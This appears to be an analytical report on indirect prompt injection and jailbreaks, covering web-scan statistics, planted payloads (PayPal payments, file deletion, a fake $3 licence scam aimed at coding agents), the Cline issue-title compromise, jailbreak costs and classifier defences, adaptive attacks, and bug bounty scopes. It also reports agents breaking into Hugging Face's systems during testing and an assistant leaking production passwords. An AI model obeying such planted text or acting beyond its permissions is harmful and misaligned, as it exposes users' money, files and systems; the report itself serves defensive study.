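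The best source for absolute numbers is *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the academic study behind the scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that Damianakis and Psounis cite. The researchers searched about half of the archive's October 2025 edition and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million. Those pages belonged to only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) in the sample.

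Site operators had placed 80.6 per cent of these injections on their own sites. Many of these operators were trying to interfere with the AI programs that copy their pages, not to get anything from the person using the AI. When the researchers added results from two other search services, the most common wording was an instruction to return random numbers. About 4,000 of the 15,387 injections in this larger collection were meant to protect a site's content, 3,000 to reveal whether a visitor was an AI, and 1,500 to improve somebody's reputation. All of them fit the definition of indirect prompt injection, but their total number is a poor measure of crime.

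Both scans could also have missed serious attacks. They searched for known phrases, so an attacker could avoid detection by using unusual wording. Common Crawl doesn't include pages behind a login, and neither scan covered private email or company documents. A criminal who wanted the accountant's client files would have more reason to email her than to put instructions on a public page and hope her assistant found it.

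### From odd web pages to payment scams

Forcepoint searched live websites for attacks and published ten examples in the same week as Google. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani describes one page with hidden instructions for sending $5,000 through PayPal, including the link and the buttons to press. Another page directed agents to a donation link on the payment service Stripe. A third contained a command to delete files from what looked like a backup folder.

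The rest of the list is less alarming. One page contained a request for a poem about corn, and another contained instructions for assistants to credit the site's author and repeat the word "cows". A page with a request for a secret key also had an instruction not to reveal "the flag". Players in hacking contests search for hidden text called a flag, so this page may have been a puzzle. Another injection was labelled "AI funnies". Sewani suggests the label was cover in case somebody inspected the page, but it may have been a joke.

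Sewani doesn't name a victim or report a completed payment. He concludes that every case ends with an AI agent carrying out a real-world action, but his only evidence is the text on the pages. Forcepoint sells protection against these attacks, which gives it a reason to present them as a working threat.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compared the two reports and noted that neither team had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Sewani, however, argued that the same wording on several sites suggested organised tooling. The academic study by Khodayari and colleagues makes this less convincing, because it found that 54 templates accounted for 95 per cent of all cases and that the request for random numbers appeared on 373 hosts. People evidently copy this kind of text even when they aren't trying to steal anything.

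By July there was better evidence that attackers were organised. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, by Zscaler, another security company, described a payment scam disguised as software documentation. The scammer had filled the site with search terms so that coding agents would find it, and had hidden text in it saying that the agent had to buy a $3 licence to fix an error. Anyone who paid in cryptocurrency received a fake key. The same person or group had ten pages on the code-sharing site GitHub, each linked to a similar website. Zscaler also found a copy of the cryptocurrency site DeBank with hidden instructions for AI systems to rank it as the genuine one.

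Somebody was therefore running a deliberate scam across several sites, which goes beyond what Google and Forcepoint had reported in April. But it isn't clear that the scam earned anything from AI agents. The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the site requested, and Zscaler thinks they may have come from earlier attacks. The site also offered the fake licence to human visitors, so even a $3 payment could have come from a person.

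Zscaler built its own agent to test the scam, and 4 of the 26 models it tried made the payment. The company called its results "measurable real-world impact", although the agent worked in a sandbox with no spending limit and no real money. Mascellino's news report, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026), states that the tests were sandboxed. But the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, says that the campaigns resulted in "financial losses". An AI wrote that summary, and Zscaler's post reports no such losses. A count of losses based on the monitor could therefore include one that nobody has shown to exist.

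Criminals now also offer tools for these attacks. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the security company Proofpoint had seen sellers develop and advertise them on closed forums, with subscriptions starting at around $150 a month. The tools hide instructions in PDFs, emails, web pages and calendar invitations, according to an August report by Cybersecurity Dive that relies on the same research. In April, Google wrote that attackers hadn't yet turned the published research into tools they could use at scale. The advertisements suggest that some were trying to by the summer. They show that sellers expect customers, but not that the tools work or that any buyer has used them to steal.

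### The Cline compromise

The clearest confirmed compromise involved Cline, an open-source coding agent. In December 2025, Cline's developers began using Anthropic's Claude to sort bug reports on Cline's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could post a report, and Claude could run commands on the machine that processed it. Rizwan (2026) admits in *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, that this was equivalent to letting every GitHub user run commands on that machine.

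An attacker could therefore put instructions in the title of a bug report and get Claude to install a program. The machine that ran Claude had few permissions, but it shared temporary storage with the system that built Cline's nightly releases. The program could tamper with that storage to get into the release system and steal the tokens, or digital keys, that Cline used to publish its software.

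| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline starts using Claude to sort bug reports |
| 1 January 2026 | Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reports the flaw privately, but Cline doesn't act on it |
| 28 January | An unknown person posts a bug report with instructions to Claude in its title |
| 9 February | Khan publishes the flaw, and Cline removes the sorting system within 30 minutes but deletes the wrong token for npm, a public software library |
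| 17 February | Somebody uses the remaining token to publish an altered version of Cline on npm, and Cline replaces it about eight hours later |

The January entry comes from Bargury's *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026). Bargury investigated the case with an AI tool and found the bug report's title in a public archive of GitHub activity. The title contained an instruction for Claude to install a supposed helper program, which came from the attacker's own copy of Cline's code. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) instead dates the attack to eight days after Khan's publication. Both dates make sense if the attacker stole the token in January and used it in February.

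That sequence is likely, but parts of it are inferred. Bargury couldn't recover the script that the helper program was supposed to run. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have used the flaw to get the token, but doesn't say when anyone did. Cline does accept that the flaw exposed the token and that an outsider then used it to publish software, which is enough to call this a confirmed compromise.

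The altered version's only unwanted action was to install OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that can run commands and read files on its host computer. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. This became "4,000 Developer Machines" in the headline of LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), which relayed another company's blog post. The number of downloads isn't the number of machines, because one computer may download a package several times and automated systems download packages too. None of these accounts gives a count of affected machines.

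The two accounts also disagree about how serious the installation was. Rizwan rates the impact on users as low and says that nobody accessed or stole their data. Likhith, whose company sells protection against such attacks, calls OpenClaw dangerous to install without permission because it keeps running in the background with access to passwords and keys. He also points to a critical flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29, but in mid-February the altered package fetched the newest version, which presumably no longer had that flaw. Cline checked its own releases and found that the main program was identical to the previous version. It couldn't check every user's computer, so its statement about user data is less certain than its statement about the package. Neither account describes anyone misusing one of these installations.

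The attacker could have done far more harm. Khan (2026) writes in *Clinejection* that the flaw would have let an attacker send malware to millions of developers through Cline's code editor extension. Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a bug hunter trying to prove a point, partly because the installed program was harmless and partly because the same account had been testing another company's systems a day earlier. Khan had tried the attack only on a copy of Cline's code, according to his statement in the AI Incident Database. That copy was public, and Bargury believes the attacker found the attack there.

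The known damage is therefore modest. Some developers had to remove a program they hadn't asked for, and Cline had to replace its keys and audit two months of releases. Nobody has published a cost for this work, so the loss remains unmeasured. The case supports the claim that one planted text can reach many people, but only one agent read the bug report, and the harm then spread through an ordinary software update.

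Cline could also have stopped the attack without a better model, either by acting on Khan's report of 1 January or by deleting the right token on 9 February.

Cline appears to be the best-documented case with real victims. Neither Zscaler's July report nor the Check Point demonstration identifies anyone who lost money or data, and none of the investigations described here estimates the losses from indirect injection.

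### What doesn't belong in the count

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No outside attacker was steering the agents, so the break-in shouldn't be counted as harm from prompt injection. It is evidence about how agents behave and how well developers contain them.

An agent can also leak secrets by accident. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a coding assistant that did this in ten sessions over three weeks, though nobody had planted any instructions. The assistant needed one access key from a company file, but it read the whole file, which also held production passwords, and sent the contents to an outside AI service.

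The theft from users of the Nx package in August 2025 is harder to classify, because the attackers did instruct other people's AI assistants. But their malicious code was already running on the victims' computers and could have searched the files itself. Counting everything they stole as injection harm would overstate the assistants' role.

### Harm that nobody notices

Few cases have been confirmed, perhaps partly because the attacks are hard to detect. Someone who lost data through EchoLeak or the flaw that Check Point found would have had little reason to suspect an attack or report one.

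Cline's users learned of the problem quickly only because the attacker used the stolen token to publish an altered package. Likhith's company, StepSecurity, flagged the package 14 minutes after it appeared because someone had published it by hand instead of through Cline's usual automated system. This was almost three weeks after the planted bug report, which the attacker had closed within about five minutes and retitled "user error". Bargury could recover the original title because a public archive records GitHub activity, but nobody keeps such an archive of private mailboxes.

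If agents had been sending $5,000 payments to strangers, the account holders would probably have complained to their banks, so the lack of such reports is some evidence that this fraud is rare. A $3 charge for a software licence might go unnoticed, and stolen data is even harder to notice because the owner still has the original. The lack of reports is therefore much weaker evidence that data theft is rare, though it is no reason to assume that thousands of hidden thefts have taken place.

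AI companies are also less likely to catch these attacks by looking for suspicious accounts, as they do with jailbreakers, because the account belongs to the victim and the attacker may not have one.

Even an investigator who looks at the right log may find nothing wrong. If the accountant's assistant forwards her client files to a stranger, the mail system records that an approved program sent a message from her account. It would record the same thing if she had asked the assistant to send them. To tell the difference, the investigator would need to see her request and everything the assistant read before it acted, including an email she may have since deleted.

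## How well each attack can be defended against

Because an injection can look like ordinary use in the logs, companies have to block the planted text beforehand or limit what it can do. With jailbreaks, a vendor can also look for suspicious accounts and ban them. These differences affect which attack to prioritize, because the largest risk isn't always the one that effort reduces most.

### Repeated attempts

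A defence that stops 99 per cent of attempts sounds strong, but attackers can try again. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and k tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries and is almost certain to succeed in 1,000. A better defence might cut the chance per try to 0.1 per cent, which lowers the attacker's chance to about 10 per cent over 100 tries and 63 per cent over 1,000. The attacker then needs about ten times as many tries for the same chance of success, so the protection depends on how much time and money each try takes.

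A jailbreaker sees every reply and can adjust, so later tries may succeed more often than the formula predicts. But each try also risks a ban. Suppose a try has a 1 per cent chance of success and a 4 per cent chance of triggering a ban. Even with unlimited tries, the attacker then has only a one in five chance of succeeding before being banned. They can open another account, but that takes time and perhaps money.

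Someone who plants an injection usually gets no feedback, but gets another try with each person whose assistant reads the text. These tries aren't independent when people use the same assistant. A text that fails against one of them will probably fail against most of the others, and a text that works could work against many.

The formula also shows when a partial defence is worth having. If an attacker emails thousands of strangers, halving p roughly halves the number of victims. But if an attacker needs only one universal jailbreak and can try 1,000 times, halving p from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent lowers their chance of success only from nearly 100 per cent to 99.3 per cent. Willison's objection to 99 per cent defences is therefore too harsh for mass attacks, though it holds for a thief who wants the accountant's files in particular and keeps emailing her.

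### Classifiers and their safety margins

For the most dangerous subjects, Anthropic uses separate classifiers to block jailbreaks rather than relying on the model to refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version of this system. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. In chemistry, for example, the rules allowed explanations of household chemicals and blocked help with acquiring restricted ones. A language model then wrote example conversations for each rule, and the researchers added translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks before training two classifiers on these conversations. One classifier checked the user's input, and the other scored the model's reply as it appeared and could cut it off partway through.

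A classifier of this kind produces a score, and the vendor sets the threshold for blocking. A lower threshold gives a wider safety margin but makes the system refuse more harmless requests.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of its jailbreak defence and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got all ten answered in at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the early version refused too many harmless requests. A later version refused over 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14 per cent for the model alone. It also refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary traffic and needed 23.7 per cent more computing power.

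*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to the original Constitutional Classifiers. The old system judged questions and replies separately, and attackers had found ways to make each look harmless by itself. The new one judges the reply together with the question. To save money, it uses a very cheap detector that reads the model's internal activity during every conversation and sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a slower, more accurate classifier. In a trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, the system flagged 0.05 per cent of requests.

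Testers spent about 1,736 hours on this system and made 198,000 attempts. They found one serious flaw, meaning a method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, and no method that worked on all eight. The older system had shown 13 serious flaws in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up between three and four flaws on average. If attempts were independent, testers would find one or none about 12 per cent of the time by luck, even with no improvement in the system. The new classifier is probably harder to beat, but one flaw is too little data to measure by how much.

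The researchers, who all work at Anthropic, acknowledge that a bounty programme doesn't attract every capable attacker. Outside experts found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, but needed automated tools and a lot of effort. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### What it takes to break a model

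By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But while an expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known method for getting help with biological misuse from one leading system, an expert took more than seven hours and had to invent a new method for another system released six months later. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

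Seven hours isn't much for a determined group, but it is long enough for a vendor to notice an account that keeps asking about pathogens, and too long for people who would only copy a prompt from a forum.

The improvement is also uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives AISI's figures as five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI suggests that subjects with few harmless uses may be easier to guard. Hardly anyone has an honest reason to ask how to make a virus more dangerous, so a wide safety margin in biology inconveniences few people. But programmers ask about security flaws every day, so a wide margin there disrupts ordinary work, as happened with Fable 5's new classifier.

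AISI compared models' capability, measured by their scores on a difficult science test, with their resistance to attack. Capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance, and AISI concluded that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the vendor puts into them.

FAR.AI's tests from July 2026 support that conclusion. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. It estimates that an attacker using FAR.AI's automated tools could find a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 that was universal in every field tested for $58, or one for cyber attacks alone for $24. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which resisted FAR.AI's attacks, it estimates that finding a universal jailbreak this way would cost more than $14,000. Every weakness FAR.AI found belonged to a known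 type that other vendors already defend against.

These prices are for an attacker who puts in little effort. Skilled attackers do better, and FAR.AI found that expertise multiplied the number of working jailbreaks by about ten for some models. The security website Penligent reports, from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 (the safety document that accompanies a model), that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI says it blocked the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones. So the $14,000 estimate is useful for comparing models, but a skilled attacker could spend less, and a state-backed hacking group could afford the full amount.

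### Why fixed test sets mislead

Many researchers test a new defence on a fixed collection of old attacks, but real attackers study the defence and change their approach. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adapted attacks against twelve published defences, some against jailbreaks and some against injection. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve, although the success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero.

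The researchers, who included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used programs that write an attack, then repeatedly score the result and revise the attack. They also ran a contest with more than 500 people.

Two of the injection defences use prompting. One marks the boundary between trusted and untrusted text, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still follows it. Old attacks succeeded against them as little as 1 per cent of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to ignore planted instructions, the success rate rose from 2 per cent to 96 per cent. Circuit Breakers, a training method against jailbreaks, failed every time. The best of four filters that look for suspicious text let through 71 per cent of attacks.

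On a selected set of tests, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded on every test.

The attackers in this study had some unrealistic advantages. They could use large amounts of computing power, and when they attacked the filters they could see how confident each filter was, which a stranger emailing the accountant could not. We can therefore infer little from the results about how often an ordinary attack would succeed, but they do undermine the claim that a defence is secure because it did well against old attacks. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

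The choice of the twelve defences also limits what we can conclude. Only two were designed mainly to stop jailbreaks, and Anthropic's classifiers weren't included. None of the twelve worked by restricting what an agent is allowed to do.

### How often injections succeed

Recent models resist familiar injections well. Choi, Kim and colleagues ran the 935 standard attacks in the AgentDojo test environment against an agent based on GPT-5.2 (*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, July 2026). Only 0.2 per cent succeeded, although the agent had no defence beyond the model's own training.

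But the 0.2 per cent figure comes from a fixed test set. When Hofer and colleagues used an automated search to write injections for GPT-5 in the same environment, about 5 per cent succeeded, and the figure rose to 30 per cent when they counted a success in any of four attempts. The studies used different models and tasks, so better attacks don't explain the whole gap between 0.2 and 5 per cent. The higher figures are still a reason not to treat 0.2 per cent as the risk from a determined attacker.

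Hofer and colleagues also found that injections they had developed on small open-weight models didn't work on GPT-5. An attacker therefore needs to practise on the target model, but for a commercial assistant this may require only a subscription.

At the success rates in Dziemian and colleagues' contest, an attacker making independent attempts would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once after 8 attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro and after 139 against Claude Opus 4.5. This difference matters a lot if the attacker has to send every email to the same suspicious person, but little if the attacker can send them to a whole mailing list.

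The newest result is better still, with none of Trajectory Labs' 720 attempts succeeding against the latest Claude models in Claude Code. But even if the true attack success rate were 0.4 per cent, there would be about a 6 per cent chance that 720 independent attempts would all fail. With the same 0.4 per cent rate, an attacker with 1,000 tries would have a 98 per cent chance of at least one success. Testers would need many thousands of attempts, including some by people who had studied the defence, to show that the rate is low enough for a product with millions of users.

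Attacks are also rare, so most of the alarms from a filter on incoming text can be false. The invented email assistant from the expected-loss example processes 500,000 outside messages a day, of which one in a million is an attack. A filter that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless messages would block 500 of them every day, while a real attack would arrive once every two days. About 999 of every 1,000 alarms would be false, and some of the blocked messages would be invoices or contracts. If staff had to check the alarms, they would soon stop reading them carefully.

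Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, compared several kinds of detector and found that none was best in every setting. A detector that ranks attacks above harmless text on average may still be unusable if its operator allows few false alarms. They also cite earlier research in which detectors flagged harmless prompts for containing words such as "ignore" or "system".

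### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

A designer can instead assume that some injections will work and limit the harm they can do. Meta's Agents Rule of Two does this by requiring human supervision only for agents that have all three of the risky properties it lists.

The accountant's assistant has all three, since it reads mail from strangers, can open client files and can send messages. Under the rule, she could let it read and summarise her mail but send the replies herself, or let it send mail but approve each message. Either way, the assistant saves her less time. Approval also becomes less reliable as the number of requests grows, because people who have clicked "yes" 50 times tend not to read the next one closely.

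Sandboxing restricts an agent with rules about which tools it may use and how. A rule might let the assistant send mail only to addresses in the accountant's client list. This blocks a planted instruction to send files to a stranger, however the attacker words it. But someone has to write the rules, and a rule that is too strict stops the accountant from answering a new client. Choi and colleagues know of no practical way to generate detailed rules automatically with high accuracy.

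CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) is a design that separates the control of an agent from the data it reads. Suppose the accountant asks her assistant to send the March invoice to the address in Tuesday's email. A planning model receives only her request and turns it into steps, which are to find the email, extract the address and send the invoice. A separate reading model extracts the address but has no tools. If the email also contains an order to forward every client file, the assistant doesn't forward them, because the planning model never reads the order and the reading model can't send anything.

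The stranger could still supply a false address. CaMeL therefore labels each piece of data with its source and checks the label before the agent acts. A rule could allow the agent to send an invoice, but not a client file, to an address from an outside email. In its strict mode, CaMeL also tracks when untrusted data affects which action the agent takes without appearing in the action itself.

The separation makes the agent less flexible. People often want an assistant to decide what to do based on what it reads, and CaMeL restricts this. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of agent failures, likewise notes that isolation in general works but limits how well an agent can combine information from several sources.

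### False facts instead of orders

Choi and colleagues mainly study an injection that contains no instructions, which they call agent data injection. An agent relies on facts supplied by its tools, such as who sent an email or whether a safety check has already run. These facts appear in the same stream of text as content written by strangers, so an attacker can imitate the format of a tool's records and make the model mistake a false detail for something the tool reported. The model still identifies the user's request correctly but has the wrong facts, unlike in role confusion, where it mistakes a stranger's words for a request from its user.

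For example, the accountant might ask her assistant to pay the invoice from her landlord. If the assistant mistakes a stranger's email for the landlord's, it will pay the stranger while carrying out the task she gave it. *SPA* (2026), a paper on securing agents, describes the same general danger, in which an agent follows the user's plan but sends money to a bank account an attacker chose.

The researchers used the attack to get three web agents, including Claude in Chrome and Google's Antigravity, to click on things the user hadn't chosen. It also worked on the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, which accepted a stranger's comment as advice from a project's maintainer and approved a code change because they treated it as one they had already reviewed.

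All three coding agents asked the user for permission before acting, but this didn't help much because the explanation on the screen relied on the same false facts and looked reasonable. This is a serious weakness in the Rule of Two when it depends on human approval. The accountant can reject a payment to a stranger only if the approval request shows whose account it is, using a source the attacker can't alter.

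To test existing defences, the researchers added 108 of these attacks to AgentDojo and ran them against GPT-5.2. The table gives the four set-ups for which they discuss both security and usefulness.

| Defence | Share of data injections that succeeded | Share of ordinary tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the model's training | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random tags on the names of data fields | 28.7% | 83.3% |
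| Progent, a sandbox with rules for tool use | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL in strict mode | 0% | 36.5% |

Defences that look for injected instructions hardly helped. A Meta classifier caught about a third of the ordinary injections but none of the 108 new ones. Another defence used a model to check whether the agent's actions matched the user's request. It approved 94 of the 108 attacks because the agent was doing the task the user had set.

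CaMeL's separation of planning from reading wasn't enough on its own. Without the source labels, 25 per cent of the attacks succeeded, because the reading model extracted false details and passed them on. The normal mode, which uses the labels, still let through 23.1 per cent. The researchers traced this to a bug that dropped some of the labels and reported it to CaMeL's developers. A corrected version might block more attacks without all the drawbacks of strict mode.

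Strict mode stopped every attack in the test but completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent. The security result also needs some caution, since the researchers hadn't designed these attacks to defeat CaMeL. CaMeL's design is a better reason to trust it than the test score, because the attacker's wording makes no difference if the labels are right and the rules cover every dangerous action. Choi and colleagues warn that writing complete rules is much harder for a real business than for a test environment.

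Some simpler changes block particular routes of attack. OpenAI's Atlas browser gives each button on a page a random identifier, so an attacker who can't guess it can't pass off a fake button as the real one. Random identifiers don't help when the agent has to add up a list, because it may count a false entry along with the real ones.

To carry out this attack, an attacker has to know the format in which an agent stores its data, and some companies keep that format on their own servers. Choi told The Hacker News, a security news site, that his team had used a jailbreak to get GPT, Claude and Gemini models to reveal the format. Stronger jailbreak defences could therefore make this kind of injection harder to prepare.

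The Hacker News reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed that the attack works, but that as of July Choi hadn't heard of any fix and there was no public report of criminals using it.

### What a structural remedy costs

A designer can defend against injection structurally by removing the agent's ability to do the harm. If the design rules out an action completely, p is zero for that action, and the formula gives zero however many times the attacker tries. For example, an assistant that can't send mail can't forward the accountant's files. It may still give her a false summary, because the remedy doesn't cover everything the agent tells her.

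How much usefulness an agent loses under strict limits depends on its job. An assistant that only summarises mail loses little if it can't send any, but a general-purpose agent loses a great deal, as the 36.5 per cent figure shows. Organisations can set strict limits on agents that handle client files and looser ones on agents that only read public web pages. This makes spending on defences against injection attractive even while models remain easy to fool, although someone still has to install and maintain the limits.

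Jailbreaks have no equivalent defense that leaves the model's abilities intact. The user is supposed to receive the model's answer, so the vendor can't block the channel that carries the harmful content. Limiting an agent's tools doesn't help much when the attacker runs the agent on their own computer and sets its permissions. The vendor has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and classifiers do this well only where few people with legitimate reasons ask similar questions.

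Withholding the dangerous ability itself is the closest thing to a structural remedy. Anthropic and OpenAI do this by giving their least restricted hacking models only to approved organisations. A developer could also remove dangerous material from the training data. AISI reported early evidence that this can keep a model from learning harmful skills while leaving useful ones intact, but it was unclear how precisely it works. Removing material might suit knowledge of pathogens, which few people need, but it suits hacking much less well because a model has to be able to find security flaws to help a hospital fix them.

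## What vendors accept as theirs to fix

Many software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws privately so the company can fix them before criminals use them. Each company decides which flaws qualify. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google pay for indirect prompt injections through their public programmes and generally exclude jailbreaks, while Anthropic's safety bounty pays only for jailbreaks.

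### What each programme pays for

OpenAI (2026) launched its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March for risks that don't meet the usual definition of a security flaw. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised in April 2026, covers the version of Copilot for personal accounts. Google started its AI Vulnerability Reward Program in October 2025, and Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000* lists the rewards.

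Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) covers biological jailbreaks. In July Anthropic opened a second channel, for jailbreaks that get hacking help from Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe the channel's terms in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Mozilla runs a bounty called 0DIN for flaws in other companies' AI products, and 0DIN's *Program Scope* covers both direct jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection.

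| Programme | What it pays for | What it excludes | Proof required |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Planted text that hijacks a user's agent, other harmful actions by agents, and leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information (no amounts announced) | Jailbreaks, which go to occasional private campaigns | An injection must work at least half the time |
| Microsoft Copilot Bounty | Flaws that affect customers' security, $250 to $30,000 | Injections with no security impact on anyone but the attacker, leaks of the system prompt, and content issues | The flaw must work on the current version and be of at least moderate severity |
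| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Harmful actions, up to $20,000, and theft of sensitive data, up to $15,000, with bonuses that can raise one reward to $30,000 | Jailbreaks and hallucinations | A verifiable exploit |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | New universal jailbreaks, up to $35,000 | Narrow jailbreaks, and technical flaws, which have a separate channel | Detailed, accurate answers to a set of harmful biology questions |
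| Anthropic's cyber channel | No payment, but accepts cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Jailbreaks in other fields | A report for Anthropic to review |
| Mozilla's 0DIN | Injections that make an app read, change or run something without authorisation, $1,000 to $15,000, and jailbreaks under a separate heading | Apps that aren't on its list | For an injection, evidence of the unauthorised action |

Google's examples resemble the accountant's case. According to Briefly's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, one is a planted prompt that makes the AI summarise all of someone's email and send the summary to the attacker. Another makes Google Home unlock a door.

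OpenAI's 50 per cent rule lets its staff confirm a report without repeating the attack hundreds of times, but it excludes attacks that work less often and reach many people. An email that hijacks one assistant in ten wouldn't qualify, although a criminal whose email reached 10,000 assistants could take over about 1,000 of them. Injections may still qualify despite the low success rates in Dziemian and colleagues' contest, because those rates average over many failed attempts and a single well-made text may work most of the time.

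Microsoft bases its rewards on what the attack achieves. It pays up to $30,000 for reports of attacks that run the attacker's code and up to $12,000 for those that disclose information. An injection that does neither seems to fit best under "inference manipulation", for which the maximum reward is $8,000, down from $30,000 in late 2024. The cut doesn't necessarily mean that Microsoft worries less about injection, because a report that fits several headings earns the highest reward among them.

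Microsoft ran a separate bounty for the Copilot in Office programs, where researchers found EchoLeak, from 17 February to 18 March 2026. Only participants in a hacking event could take part. The bounty excluded flaws in agents that users had built insecurely, so if the accountant's firm had built its own assistant on Copilot and given it too much access, Microsoft wouldn't have paid anyone under that bounty for finding the mistake.

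### Why most programmes exclude jailbreaks

Traditional security is concerned with whether someone has crossed a boundary into another person's data or systems. A stranger who gets an accountant's AI assistant to forward her files has crossed that boundary, but a user who gets a chatbot to write a racist poem has not, because the poem was produced in the user's own account and involved nobody else's data.

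Google's 2023 rules, since replaced, drew the clearest distinction between attacks that affect only the attacker and attacks that affect someone else. They excluded forbidden content that people produce "in your own session", but accepted injections that change a victim's account without the victim noticing. Microsoft similarly excludes injections that affect only the attacker. The distinction also fits OpenAI's decision to pay for outputs that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning, because the information belongs to OpenAI even though the user gets it in their own conversation.

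A vendor also has to be able to fix the flaws it pays people to report. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish a security vulnerability, a loophole that needs a fix, from an abuse risk, which often comes with a useful feature and needs protection against misuse at scale. When Microsoft closed the image route that EchoLeak used, no attacker could use it anymore. A vendor can block a jailbreak technique, but the model still has the forbidden ability, and someone may find another way to reach it.

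Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that in June 2026 Apostol Vassilev of NIST published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. A vendor that paid a bounty for every jailbreak would therefore keep paying indefinitely. But the proof doesn't settle how hard the remaining jailbreaks are to find, and a vendor can make them much harder to find, as Anthropic has with its classifiers. Injection has the same problem wherever a vendor relies on the model to recognise planted instructions, but it suits a bounty better because the vendor can also close attack routes in the system around the model.

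The boundary test makes sense for a product security team, whose job is to protect the company's customers, but it doesn't account for harm to people outside the conversation. If someone jailbreaks a model and uses it to break into a hospital, they cross the hospital's boundary, not the vendor's, but the harm to patients is the same either way.

The test is also harder to apply when a vendor reserves some abilities for approved users. A member of the public who jailbreaks Astra into writing exploits gains an ability that OpenAI reserves for vetted defenders, much as an ordinary employee might gain an administrator's powers. OpenAI directs reports of users exceeding their permissions to its separate Security Bug Bounty, so it already treats the employee's case as a security flaw. The jailbreak seems to differ only in that the vendor enforces the limit with a classifier instead of a password.

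### Serious findings with nowhere to go

Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, argue that the exclusions leave people who find dangerous jailbreaks with no safe way to report them. Posting a powerful jailbreak publicly would let criminals use it until the vendor blocked it, and a private report may never reach anyone who can act on it. Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) also exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

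SpaceXAI asks people to email reports about model behaviour to a safety address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to that address, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Google prefers to receive jailbreak reports through its products because, it says, fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this and found that a user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but can't describe the technique that produced it, and that Google doesn't acknowledge the report. Microsoft does a little better because it accepts content issues through its security portal, though its Copilot bounty doesn't usually pay for them.

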